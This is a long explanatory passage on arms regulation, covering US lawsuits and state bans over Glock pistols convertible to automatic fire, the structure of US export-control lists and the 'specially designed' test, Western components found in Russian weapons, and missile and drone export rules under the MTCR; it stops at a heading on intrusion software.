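Chicago sued Glock in 2024. New Jersey and Minnesota sued on the same day that December, Baltimore and the state of Maryland sued together in February 2025, and Delaware sued in October 2026. The plaintiffs mainly allege that Glock kept selling a design it knew people could easily convert. Delaware alleges that the company ignored warnings and failed to adopt safety measures (WGMD's *Delaware Sues Glock Over Firearm Conversions*). Minnesota wants money and a court order requiring Glock to modify the pistol.

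The case for redesign is that thousands of anonymous people can print a switch, but one company decides how a Glock pistol works. A design change would apply to every pistol it sells afterwards. Giffords argues that the pistol's design makes it uniquely easy to convert, which implies that other makers already sell pistols without the problem. If a maker knows that a harmless-looking feature lets people turn its pistol into a machine gun, and can remove the feature at modest cost without making the pistol worse for lawful owners, there seems to be no good reason to keep it.

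Gun-rights groups reply that the pistol is lawful and the switch isn't. In its complaint against a Maryland ban on these pistols, the NRA (2026) argues that the Second Amendment protects handguns in common use and that the ban covers nearly every Glock and Glock-style pistol on the market. People who fit switches are already committing serious felonies, so the NSSF argues that a further rule does little to deter them while burdening lawful buyers and shops.

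Very few owners of these pistols ever fit a switch, so a sales ban restricts many people to reach a few. A redesign burdens buyers much less, provided they can buy the redesigned pistol. But it does nothing about the Glocks that people already own, which last for decades. Someone who wants a convertible pistol can buy a used one or steal one, so for years a change in new pistols might reduce conversions only a little.

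### The 2005 immunity and the Mexico ruling

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which Congress passed in 2005, bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers for harm that results from someone else's criminal misuse of a gun. It goes much further than the limits in ordinary tort law, such as the component-parts doctrine, which usually protects the maker of a sound generic part. PLCAA allows some suits over defective designs, but when a person commits a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats that crime as the sole legal cause of the injury. That rules out most claims that a pistol was defective because a criminal could convert it.

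Another exception, the *predicate exception*, has mattered more. It allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. State legislatures can therefore make suits possible by passing such statutes. New York passed the first law of this kind. According to Everytown, New York added an explicit requirement in 2024 that handgun makers take steps to keep their guns from becoming machine guns. Maryland passed its own law that year, and Baltimore's suit was the first to use it.

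In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how far the predicate exception extends. Mexico had sued several gun makers, alleging that they aided and abetted dealers who illegally supplied drug cartels. The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it with the aim of making it succeed, and that a maker doesn't do this merely by knowing that some unnamed dealers will break the law. Mexico had also complained that the makers failed to use serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. Kagan answered that federal law doesn't require such serial numbers, and that failing to use them doesn't make a company an accomplice.

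That passage poses a problem for the suits against Glock, which also concern a failure to improve a design. But the states accuse Glock itself of violating state law, not just of helping somebody else commit a crime. In her concurrence, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson faulted Mexico for attacking practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit. That objection is much weaker where a state legislature has told gun makers to guard against conversion.

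Trial judges have so far let the suits continue. A New Jersey judge found in October 2025 that the Mexico decision does not bar the state's claims (Field (2025), in *Glock Loses Bid To Toss New Jersey AG's Gun Violence Suit*). In Chicago, Judge Allen Walker held that the city's claims fall under an exception to PLCAA, citing its allegations of deceptive and unfair practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025). A Baltimore judge also refused to dismiss in March 2026, which the plaintiffs' lawyers counted as the fifth such refusal (Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2026)). The judges have not decided whether Glock did anything wrong, because at this stage they take the complaint's allegations as true.

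Appeals courts could still undo this run of victories. In February 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a lower court to hear Smith & Wesson's early appeal in a separate case. Glock cited that order when it asked Walker for permission to appeal, but Walker refused again, according to Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026). The industry is also contesting the state statutes that the predicate exception relies on. The Shooting Wire (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has let the NSSF's renewed challenge to New Jersey's law proceed.

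### State bans on convertible pistols

A legislature can avoid PLCAA by regulating sales directly instead of waiting for lawsuits. California did so with AB 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Since July 1, 2026, licensed dealers there may not sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol". The law also expands the "reasonable controls" that gun companies must adopt to include measures to prevent the installation and use of a switch (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025)). Police may still buy the pistols, and dealers may sell stock they acquired before 2026.

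The bill's supporters describe it as a design standard. Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group, says makers can sell their pistols in California again once the pistols no longer work with switches and meet the state's other rules. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a pistol can go back for laboratory testing without meeting newer requirements if its maker changes only the offending features. Critics note that a small block moulded into the existing frame doesn't satisfy the law, and they take this as a sign that the law's real target is the Glock.

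New York, Connecticut and Maryland have since passed similar laws, according to Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel (2026), who wrote the California bill. New York's law, adopted in May 2026, bans the sale of any semi-automatic pistol that a person can readily convert by hand or with common household tools (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). Maryland's law also applies to people who make, buy or receive the pistols (The Baltimore Banner).

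Gun-rights groups have challenged all four laws, and by the end of November 2026 federal judges had disagreed about whether to block them. The US Justice Department sued California on the day the state's ban took effect, but a judge soon refused to halt the law (Edwards (2026), in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). In Connecticut, Judge Kari Dooley blocked the ban on September 30, hours before it was to start. Days later Judge Richard Bennett refused to block Maryland's ban, and in November Glock sued Maryland (Knighton (2026), in *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). The NRA and its allies sued New York in August.

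The two autumn rulings disagree about whether a state can ban a pistol because of the danger it poses when combined with a conversion device. Bennett described convertible pistols as guns that a 3D-printed device can turn into combat weapons, and he held that the ban fits a tradition of restricting excessively dangerous weapons. Dooley considered the pistol as sold. She reasoned that if the possibility of illegal modification were enough, a state could ban all rifles and shotguns, since anyone can saw off a barrel (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*). The comparison is imperfect because no factory can make a barrel that resists a saw, whereas the states say a different pistol design would resist a conversion device.

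Dooley's other objection is harder to answer. Connecticut's law applied only to newly made pistols, so a gun made on September 30 could stay on sale while an identical one made the next day could not. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Dooley found the state had not adequately explained the difference. Exempting older guns makes a ban easier to pass and easier on shops, but it undercuts the claim that the guns are too dangerous to sell.

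The Supreme Court's decision in *Viramontes v. Cook County*, which concerns a local ban on semi-automatic rifles such as the AR-15, could weaken or strengthen Bennett's approach, because the appeals court above him has upheld Maryland's ban on such rifles on similar grounds. On November 23, 2026, NRA-ILA (2026), the NRA's lobbying arm, wrote that argument in the case was days away.

### The redesigned pistols

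Soon after California passed its law, Glock announced design changes and said it would discontinue its existing line. It denied that the law was the reason, according to NRA-ILA (2026). The announcement weakens any claim that the company couldn't alter the pistol, but it doesn't establish that the alteration works. In April 2026 Minnesota expanded its suit to allege that Glock's new models are still susceptible to conversion devices.

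If Minnesota is right, a single redesign may not be enough to prevent conversion, because the people who make switches can redesign them too, and with a 3D printer they can do it faster than a factory can retool. A law like New York's, which covers pistols that can be readily converted, would then hold a maker responsible for devices that didn't exist when it designed the gun. A narrower definition avoids that problem. The NRA describes Maryland's ban as covering pistols with one particular cross-shaped trigger part, which a maker can check for before selling a pistol. But a maker could remove that part and still leave the pistol easy to convert another way.

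Glock says it had to sue because Connecticut officials gave no clear answer when it asked whether certain pistols violated the state's new law (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*).

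## Export-control lists of parts and components

The law can treat a gun's receiver as the gun, but a fighter aircraft or radar has thousands of parts, none of which obviously represents the whole, and many of its suppliers also sell to airlines and car makers. US export officials therefore list the most sensitive items by name, control unnamed parts according to what they were developed for, and consider the buyer's identity and purpose when the lists don't cover an item.

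### The two lists

The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Whether a company needs a licence to export a listed item depends on the item and often on the destination.

Each category of the Munitions List usually starts with complete weapons and works down through systems and parts to technical data, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). Some entries name a part, such as muzzle brakes for large guns, while others describe a part by its purpose. For example, the firearms category in *The United States Munitions List* (eCFR) includes parts specially designed to convert a semi-automatic gun to automatic fire. A Glock switch, which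 domestic law treats as a machine gun, is therefore also a munition under export law. The buyer's intended use does not by itself determine whether an item belongs on the list.

The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles), and five product groups, lettered A to E. Each entry's code begins with its category number and group letter. In 9A610, the entry for military aircraft, the 9 is the category, the A means equipment, and the 6 marks the "600 series" of military items, most of which the State Department used to control.

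BIS also has authority over US-made goods that aren't on its list, wherever in the world they are. It classifies these as EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most can be exported to most countries without a licence.

The clearest entries list features that an exporter can measure or check on a specification sheet. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* gives the example of entry 2A226, which covers valves that are at least 5 millimetres in nominal size, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys of them.

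Officials can write an entry like that only when the sensitive version of a part differs measurably from the ordinary one. They can't do it for every part of a military aircraft, because there are too many and suppliers change them all the time. A list of part numbers would be out of date as soon as a supplier renumbered its catalogue, and an entry for "pumps" would also cover those in washing machines. Entry 9A610 therefore ends with a paragraph, 9A610.x, that controls parts "specially designed" for military aircraft without listing them. BIS calls this a catch-all paragraph, which is confusing because a catch-all control depends on the buyer, not the part.

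### "Specially designed", step by step

The present definition of "specially designed" took effect in October 2013, as part of a reform that moved many military parts from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The State Department wanted lists that named more items and relied less on open-ended wording. The two departments use nearly the same definition. It covers a wide range of items and then excludes many of them, a structure that BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) calls "catch and release".

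Paragraph (a) can cover an item in two ways. Under (a)(1), an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. BIS illustrates this with an entry for devices that set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that could in principle set off a charge, but it isn't covered because its short range and simple coding are ordinary. A device with longer range, interference-resistant coding and signals specific to blasting caps would be covered. For complete products and for materials, (a)(1) is the entire test.

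Parts face a much broader rule. Under (a)(2), any part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software "for use in or with" a listed item is caught, whether or not it matters to performance. On its own this would control every screw in a military aircraft, so paragraph (b) lists six releases, and a part needs to meet only one of them:

1. The government has already classified the part, in a formal decision, as EAR99 or under an entry that doesn't use the words "specially designed".
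2. The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder.
3. The part has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in a product that is or was in production and is either unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls, the lightest kind.
4. The developer knew that the part would go into both controlled products and products that are unlisted or lightly controlled.
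5. The developer made a general-purpose part, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. The developer knew that the part was only for unlisted products, or for a mix of unlisted and lightly controlled ones.

The second release is a closed list. BIS says it deliberately avoided subjective words such as "insignificant", so a bolt made for a fighter out of an expensive alloy is released, while a plain bracket made for the same aircraft has to qualify some other way. A fixed list gives exporters firm answers, though some are odd. The ATF rule on unfinished receivers instead uses eight unweighted factors.

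The last three releases depend on what the developer knew during development, which the exporter must prove with documents from that period, such as marketing plans, contracts or patent filings. Later sales make no difference. Without such documents, these releases don't apply, even if the part is obviously ordinary.

The third release depends on where the part, or its equivalent, is used now, not on the part's history. BIS gives the example of a company that sells a component someone else developed twenty years ago. The company can't prove what the developer intended, but the third release may cover the component if the same component is used in consumer goods now in production.

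That release makes sense. If an ordinary pick-up truck contains the same part, a foreign air force can buy the truck's version, so requiring a licence for the aircraft version would deny it very little.

### One fuel pump, two results

BIS gives the example of a fuel pump in production for a civil aircraft that is subject only to anti-terrorism controls. The pump's maker wants to sell a version for a military aircraft.

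Like every exporter, the maker must check the Munitions List first. Suppose it includes neither the aircraft nor the pump, and the aircraft falls under entry 9A610 on the Commerce list. Paragraph (a)(2) then covers the pump because it is a component for use in a listed item. The maker next checks the releases. The first two don't apply, since the maker has no earlier government ruling and a pump isn't a fastener, but the third might.

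In BIS's first version, the maker changes only the pump's shape, so that it fits the space in the military aircraft, and fuel flows at the same rate. A part counts as "equivalent" if its form has changed solely to make it fit, so the third release applies and the pump is not specially designed for the military aircraft.

In the second version, the maker changes the pump's shape and uses stronger materials so that it can work at higher pressure. The third release does not apply because the pump's performance is now different. Suppose the maker developed this version only for the military aircraft. Then the fourth release does not apply because the maker had no civil product in mind, the fifth because it had a particular aircraft in mind, and the sixth because that aircraft is controlled. The pump falls under 9A610.x, and its maker needs a licence to export it to many destinations.

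The first pump may still be controlled. BIS tells exporters to check the rest of the list, where a less restrictive entry for civil aircraft parts may apply. An exporter may have to apply the "specially designed" test as many as three times to one part.

The fourth release would have covered the second pump if the maker had planned from the start to sell the high-pressure version to a civil aircraft builder too, and had kept records of that plan. The third release will cover it if a civil aircraft in production later uses the same pump. The metal and the pressure would be the same in each case. The test measures how closely a part is tied to military products, not how much it adds to the aircraft. That tie is a reasonable proxy for how much a licence requirement would deny a foreign military.

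A supplier with a civil customer, good records and a lawyer can plan ahead to keep a part out of the 600 series, while a small firm that makes the same part for one military programme can't. A company that disagrees with a part's classification can ask for a ruling, but BIS will release the part only if Commerce, Defense and State all agree.

### When a controlled part goes into a larger product

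A foreign manufacturer may lawfully buy American parts and build them into another product. Ending export controls at that point would let anyone avoid them by putting a controlled part inside something else, but applying them to every such product would require the United States to license a large share of the world's electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses the percentage of controlled American content in a foreign-made product to decide whether the controls still apply.

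Under what lawyers call the *de minimis* rule, BIS has no authority over a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* explain the sum:

share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product) × 100

Only US parts that would need a licence to go to the product's destination count as controlled content. Both values are fair market prices.

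Suppose a company outside the United States makes a surveying drone that sells for $2,000. It contains $400 worth of American chips that would need a licence to go to the customer's country, and $300 worth of American connectors that wouldn't. Only the chips count, and their share of the price is 20 percent, so the drone is outside BIS's authority. If the customer is in Iran, the limit is 10 percent and the drone is over it. The connectors might also need a licence for Iran, which would raise the share to 35 percent.

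If the company finds a cheaper motor supplier and cuts the drone's price to $1,500, the same chips rise to 26.7 percent of its value, and the drone becomes subject to US rules for the first customer too. The company may not need a licence, since many items under BIS's authority ship without one, but it now has to check. A percentage of value is easy to calculate but has little to do with danger, since the chip that guides a drone may cost much less than its battery.

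BIS makes exceptions where the proxy would be most misleading. It sets no minimum share for 600-series parts in products going to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. If the high-pressure fuel pump costs $5,000 and goes into a foreign-built aircraft worth $5 million, it makes up 0.1 percent of the value, but BIS still has authority over the sale of that aircraft to China. The reshaped pump would not give BIS that authority. Some encryption technology and some chip-making equipment bound for advanced factories also have no minimum share.

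Under State Department rules, which set no percentage threshold, an item on the Munitions List stays controlled after someone builds it into a product that isn't on the list, unless the regulations make a specific exception. Exporters call this the *see-through rule* because officials look through the finished product to the part inside. Lester (2020) reported in *US DDTC publishes FAQ on "see-through rule"* that the State Department told exporters its controls "do not disappear" when an item is built into another product.

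One munitions part can bring an entire commercial aircraft under the State Department's rules, as the training firm Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* explains. The rules apply even if nobody has turned the aircraft into a weapon, because exporting the aircraft also exports the part. Boeing's passenger jets, for example, had a gyroscope chip called the QRS11 in their cockpit instruments, and the chip also had military uses. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle allegations that it had exported jets containing the chip without the State Department's permission.

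The argument for the rule is that a buyer can take a product apart. An air force that can't buy the gyroscope might buy the airliner to get it, though at far greater expense. The argument against the rule is that foreign manufacturers respond by avoiding American parts altogether. Some advertise their products as "ITAR-free", referring to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. When buyers turn to other suppliers, the US government has less control over later sales.

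The government has relaxed the rule in some cases, notably for spacecraft. Some munitions parts come under BIS's authority once a manufacturer builds them into a civil product, but BIS's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules* says these parts always count as controlled content in the percentage calculation.

### Catch-all controls and is-informed letters

Some parts aren't on a list, aren't specially designed for anything and are worth only a few dollars. Regulators control the transaction for these parts, through catch-all rules that depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. BIS has such rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Section 744.21 of its regulations adds military end uses in countries that include Belarus, China and Myanmar.

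Under BIS's *Complete list of Key terms used in the “Specially Designed” Decision Tool*, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Suppose a trader orders navigation chips, says they are for washing machines, and asks for delivery next door to a missile factory. An exporter who ships them can't defend the sale by saying that no one told it the chips were for missiles.

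BIS publishes names of military buyers, but it warns that its list for Russia and Belarus is not exhaustive, so exporters have to judge for themselves whether an unlisted customer is military.

The knowledge standard is weak when a seller has no suspicious facts to ignore, as when a chip passes from its maker to a distributor, then to a trader in a third country, and then to someone in Russia. The standard works when the last honest company in the chain looks into its buyer and the buyer has been careless enough to leave warning signs.

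In an *is-informed letter*, the government tells a company that a named transaction or item now needs a licence, so the company can no longer claim ignorance. Under section 744.21(b), BIS can do this for "any item" if it sees an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in one of the countries covered. It can write to one exporter or publish a notice to everyone. According to BIS, nine provisions in the same part of the regulations give it this kind of power. A company that receives such a notice while goods are in transit must stop the shipment until it gets a licence.

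Nvidia, the chip designer, has received several such letters. In August 2022 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips, then its best for AI, to China and Russia. BIS published general rules on advanced chips about six weeks later. In April 2025 Nvidia learned that it also needed a licence for the H20, a chip it had designed for China to stay within the published limits. Companies can build products just below any measurable limit, and a letter lets officials respond in days without redrafting the rule.

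A letter is fast, but it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can carry on until it gets its own. The public may learn of the letter only because the recipient is a listed company with duties to its shareholders, and nobody outside the government can comment beforehand. This seems reasonable as a stopgap before a general rule, but if letters permanently replace the rule, companies are left guessing which of their lawful products will be next. The government has since used its export powers on AI models too, in its 2026 order on two of Anthropic's Claude models.

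### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine has been the hardest test of this system, because Ukraine recovers Russian weapons. Technicians take apart downed missiles and drones, photograph the circuit boards and read the manufacturers' names off the chips.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the first large count in August 2022. Its researchers examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 different kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds were subject to US export controls. If that figure is about right, more than three-quarters of the kinds were uncontrolled. These were mostly ordinary electronics that a company could sell almost anywhere, so Russia had needed to evade the lists for only a minority of the parts.

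The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan responded with a shared list of high-priority goods for Russia. By 2024 it had 50 entries in several tiers, with integrated circuits at the top. Officials decided what to include partly by examining recovered weapons, working back from the harm to the parts. The list identifies goods by customs code instead of technical performance, so customs officers can apply it without an engineer. But the codes describe broad types of goods, so a chip for a microwave oven is treated like a chip for a missile, and having an ordinary civilian equivalent no longer exempts a part. Officials could accept that for one hostile country at war, but applied to all trade, the list would cover most of the electronics industry.

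Ukraine's military intelligence agency runs a public database of the foreign parts still turning up in weapons. It listed 5,534 components from 190 weapons on March 2, 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), and 5,816 components from 202 weapons by early August, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). Both totals average about 29 components per weapon. The total rose because analysts examined more weapons, so the increase is little evidence of whether the flow of parts has grown or shrunk.

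After one attack in October 2025, the office of the President of Ukraine said that the weapons Russia had launched contained 102,785 foreign-made components, about 100,688 of them in drones. Russia launched 496 drones that night, and 100,688 is exactly 203 for each. Officials evidently multiplied a typical count per drone by the number of drones, so the figure gives a fair idea of scale but is not an inventory. Only about 250 of the drones were Shaheds, the main Russian attack type, so the total is too high if the others were simpler.

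Counts for single weapons are more solid. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that an Iskander-M ballistic missile contained more than 147 foreign components, a Geran-5 jet drone more than 115 and a Geran-4 more than 46, from at least eight countries (h.ua, *Сибіга*, 2026). *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that 52 of the 93 foreign parts in that missile were American. The American share varies a good deal between weapons. Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American* also reports that, according to Ukraine, the share across Russian precision weapons was 72 percent. All these numbers come from Ukraine, which is at war and wants tighter sanctions, and the brand name on a chip doesn't show who sold it to Russia.

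Manufacturing dates are better evidence of how well the controls work, because parts found in 2022 could have come from Russia's old stock. In mid-August 2026, Ukraine shot down a Geran-4 over the Kyiv region that contained American and European parts made months earlier (Yurchenko, *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, 2026). Some of the American chips were dated March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Those chips ended up in a Russian weapon within about five months of being made, more than four years after the United States and its allies tightened their rules.

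Most of the parts seem to reach Russia through other countries. Chuang (2026) reports in *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* that Ukraine found Japanese electronics in about 90 percent of the cruise missiles and drones Russia used in attacks, and that most were civilian parts that had passed through third countries. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) describes China as the main source of goods that Russia's defence industry can no longer obtain in the West, including microelectronics and drone components. It recommends that the EU set up a permanent unit to track Chinese exports to Russia and to transit countries.

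Prices are one sign that the controls have had some effect. Researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters charged Russia 87 percent more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while prices for the same goods elsewhere rose 9 percent. Russia gets fewer parts for its money, which matters in a long war. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions, also says that export restrictions have had results, though not enough of them (BlackSeaNews' *Вони щось не те роблять*). In October 2026 he said that Russia's attempts to replace Western microelectronics had failed, according to 24 Канал's *Російський ВПК повністю залежний від іноземних деталей* (2026).

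If he is right, Russia has few good substitutes for these parts, and a control that stopped them would do real damage to its weapons production. But chips are small, cheap and made by the million, and traders in dozens of countries can resell them. Penalties for the exporters that authorities catch are modest. YAC News counts $5.6 million in Commerce Department fines against six firms over exports to Russia since January 2025, an average of less than $1 million each.

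Ukraine has started to trace the parts much as police trace guns. By July 2026 it had given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered components, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). A manufacturer may be able to match a number to the distributor that bought the part, and investigators can follow the sales from there. Like an is-informed letter, such tracing helps meet the knowledge standard, because a distributor whose chips have already turned up in a missile can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect the next order from the same customer.

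Some of the foreign parts are so ordinary that no parts list would sensibly include them. In November 2026 journalists reported finding SIM cards in Russian drones. The cards had been activated in Lithuania in 2024, and the European Commission urged member states to investigate (UNN's *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии* (2026)). Unlike a chip, which its maker cannot control after shipping it, a SIM card works only while a phone company provides the service, so the company can switch it off after the sale.

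## Controls on missiles, drones and intrusion software

Export controls on parts stop very little when a weapon is built from ordinary electronics, so some rules apply to the finished platform instead. Two international arrangements do this and leave much of the payload to other rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader pact on weapons and dual-use goods, has covered the systems that deliver and run spyware since 2013.

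The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary association of 35 countries that coordinate their export licensing. Seven of them founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and its members later extended it to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. It is not a treaty and has no secretariat, and each government decides its own exports. Other arrangements cover the warheads, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, for chemical and biological materials, the Australia Group.

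### The payload and range test

The regime's strictest class, Category I, includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever the buyer wants them for, and do not authorise exports of the factories that make them.

The weight is roughly that of a nuclear warhead a country with fairly basic technology might build. Chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum weight, as FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains, so the regime also lists rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with a lighter load. These fall into Category II, where governments have more discretion.

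The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload as all the mass a system can carry or deliver that does not help keep it flying. A drone's payload includes its cameras and any removable parachute, as well as any bombs. A 500 kg camera counts the same as a 500 kg bomb, so an unarmed aircraft can be in Category I.

Payload and range trade against each other because an aircraft can lift only so much. Suppose a drone can take off with a total of M kilograms of fuel and payload, and burns b kilograms of fuel per kilometre. With a payload of P, its range is roughly

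R = (M − P) ÷ b

Suppose a drone can carry 700 kg of fuel and payload combined and burns 0.5 kg of fuel per kilometre. The maker advertises a payload of 400 kg, below the 500 kg limit, which leaves 300 kg of fuel and a range of 600 km. But a buyer could replace 100 kg of fuel with cargo and carry 500 kg for 400 km, so the drone belongs in Category I. If the combined mass were only 600 kg, a 500 kg payload would leave enough fuel for 200 km, and the drone would be in Category II.

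Real aircraft are more complicated, since they burn more fuel when heavy and may have no room for the extra cargo. Officials therefore need engineering data as well as the brochure to work out what an aircraft could do. The US government's handbook to the list, MTCR (2017), gives the example of a space rocket that its maker specifies for small satellites but that might be able to carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km.

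### The Black Shaheen dispute

The result also depends on how one measures range, as a dispute between allies showed. In 1998 France announced that it would sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, a version of a cruise missile it had developed with the United Kingdom. The United States objected that the missile was in Category I.

According to *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, France and the United Kingdom had calculated the missile's range at sea level. This gave a lower figure because a jet engine uses more fuel per kilometre in the thick air near the ground, and the missile flew much of its route higher up. France sold the missile even though a US Air Force intelligence centre put its range at more than 250 miles, or about 400 km.

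In 2002 the members agreed to define a drone or cruise missile's range as the one-way distance it can fly with full tanks and no wind, at its most fuel-efficient speed and height. Limits that an operator could remove, such as the reach of the radio link, do not count.

The new definition settled how to do the calculation, but it could not force governments to refuse sales. Lewis concluded that the United Kingdom had agreed in about 2009 to sell the same family of missile to Saudi Arabia, though neither government had confirmed it. Makers also learned to keep just within the limit. Russia and India gave the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 km. A Russian defence official said that Moscow was "not keen" to sell the missile to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range.

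### Drones under a rule written for missiles

Large surveillance drones can pass the same test as cruise missiles, although the handbook treats re-use as the critical difference between them because drones are designed to return. The range test counts a one-way trip, so a drone that can patrol 200 km from its base and return has a range of at least 400 km.

The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, so it does not restrict sales of the F-16 fighter, which can carry far more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km. The regime can apply if an engineer converts a crewed aircraft to fly itself, although the aircraft carries much the same load as before.

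By the late 2010s, American officials thought the rule was costing the country sales without keeping drones from anyone. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 1987 threshold now covered many aircraft that posed no serious nuclear threat. Members were turning down buyers who could go to suppliers outside the regime that were less careful about proliferation. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines but has never joined, and press and expert reports name it as an exporter of Category I drones.

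In March 2018 the United States proposed treating slower drones as Category II, and it eventually published a speed limit of 800 km per hour. The handbook gives the usual speed of drones other than cruise missiles as 360 to 640 km per hour, and cruise missiles fly close to the speed of sound or faster, so the limit falls between the two. But the regime works by consensus, and after more than two years some members still would not agree.

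On July 24, 2020, the United States adopted the change on its own. The policy covered drones such as the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Cruise missiles and drone factories stayed under the old approach, and buyers of unarmed drones still needed American permission to arm them.

Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines. He wrote that a presumption is not a ban and, like the presumption of innocence, must be possible to overcome. The guidelines partly support him because they leave each decision to the exporting government, but they also state that members will approve Category I transfers "only on rare occasions". A standing exception for a whole class of aircraft is hard to reconcile with that limit, even if officials still review every sale.

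Experts also disagreed about the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that some experts fear buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents, while RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger of conversion. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had a different worry: if members relaxed the rule for drones because armies now used them in ordinary warfare, they could later make the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic missiles.

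The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, and the second Trump administration went much further. On September 15, 2025, the State Department said it would review drone exports case by case under its general arms sales policy, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters (2025). An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States wanted to be the "premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

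The Missile Technology Control Regime's list still includes the 500 kg payload and 300 km range thresholds, but approval of American drone exports now depends mostly on the buyer. When the new US policy came out, the Washington Institute (2025) observed that there were no clear principles yet on which drones could go to which countries.

### Civil drones and detachable equipment

The Commerce Department controls civil drones at lower thresholds than the MTCR's. Until 2026, a drone that could fly for just 30 minutes could need a licence for export to most countries. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) loosened the rules for drones that fly for less than an hour. It also let companies send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without an individual licence, provided the drones couldn't carry 500 kg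 for 300 km.

A final rule in August raised the main endurance threshold to three hours, and exporters can now send most drones below it to most countries without a licence. The missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more, whatever it carries. A drone with less than three hours' endurance would have to average more than 100 km per hour to fly that far, so below the threshold the range limit mainly affects fast aircraft.

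The August rule also keeps some short-endurance drones under the stricter controls if they carry certain lasers, thermal imagers or navigation systems. The bureau was concerned about "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads", as quoted by Steptoe. Without the exception, a buyer could order a cheap drone, remove a thermal camera that would have needed a licence by itself, and throw the drone away. The exception is meant to keep the sensor, rather than the drone, from the buyer.

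China's commerce ministry announced revised drone controls in October 2026, in force from November 18. They too use a three-hour endurance figure, and they also cover autopilots, certain engines and drones with large spraying systems, according to Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. China is the main exporter of small drones, and its figures are now similar to those of the country most worried about them.

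### What the 2013 intrusion-software entries cover

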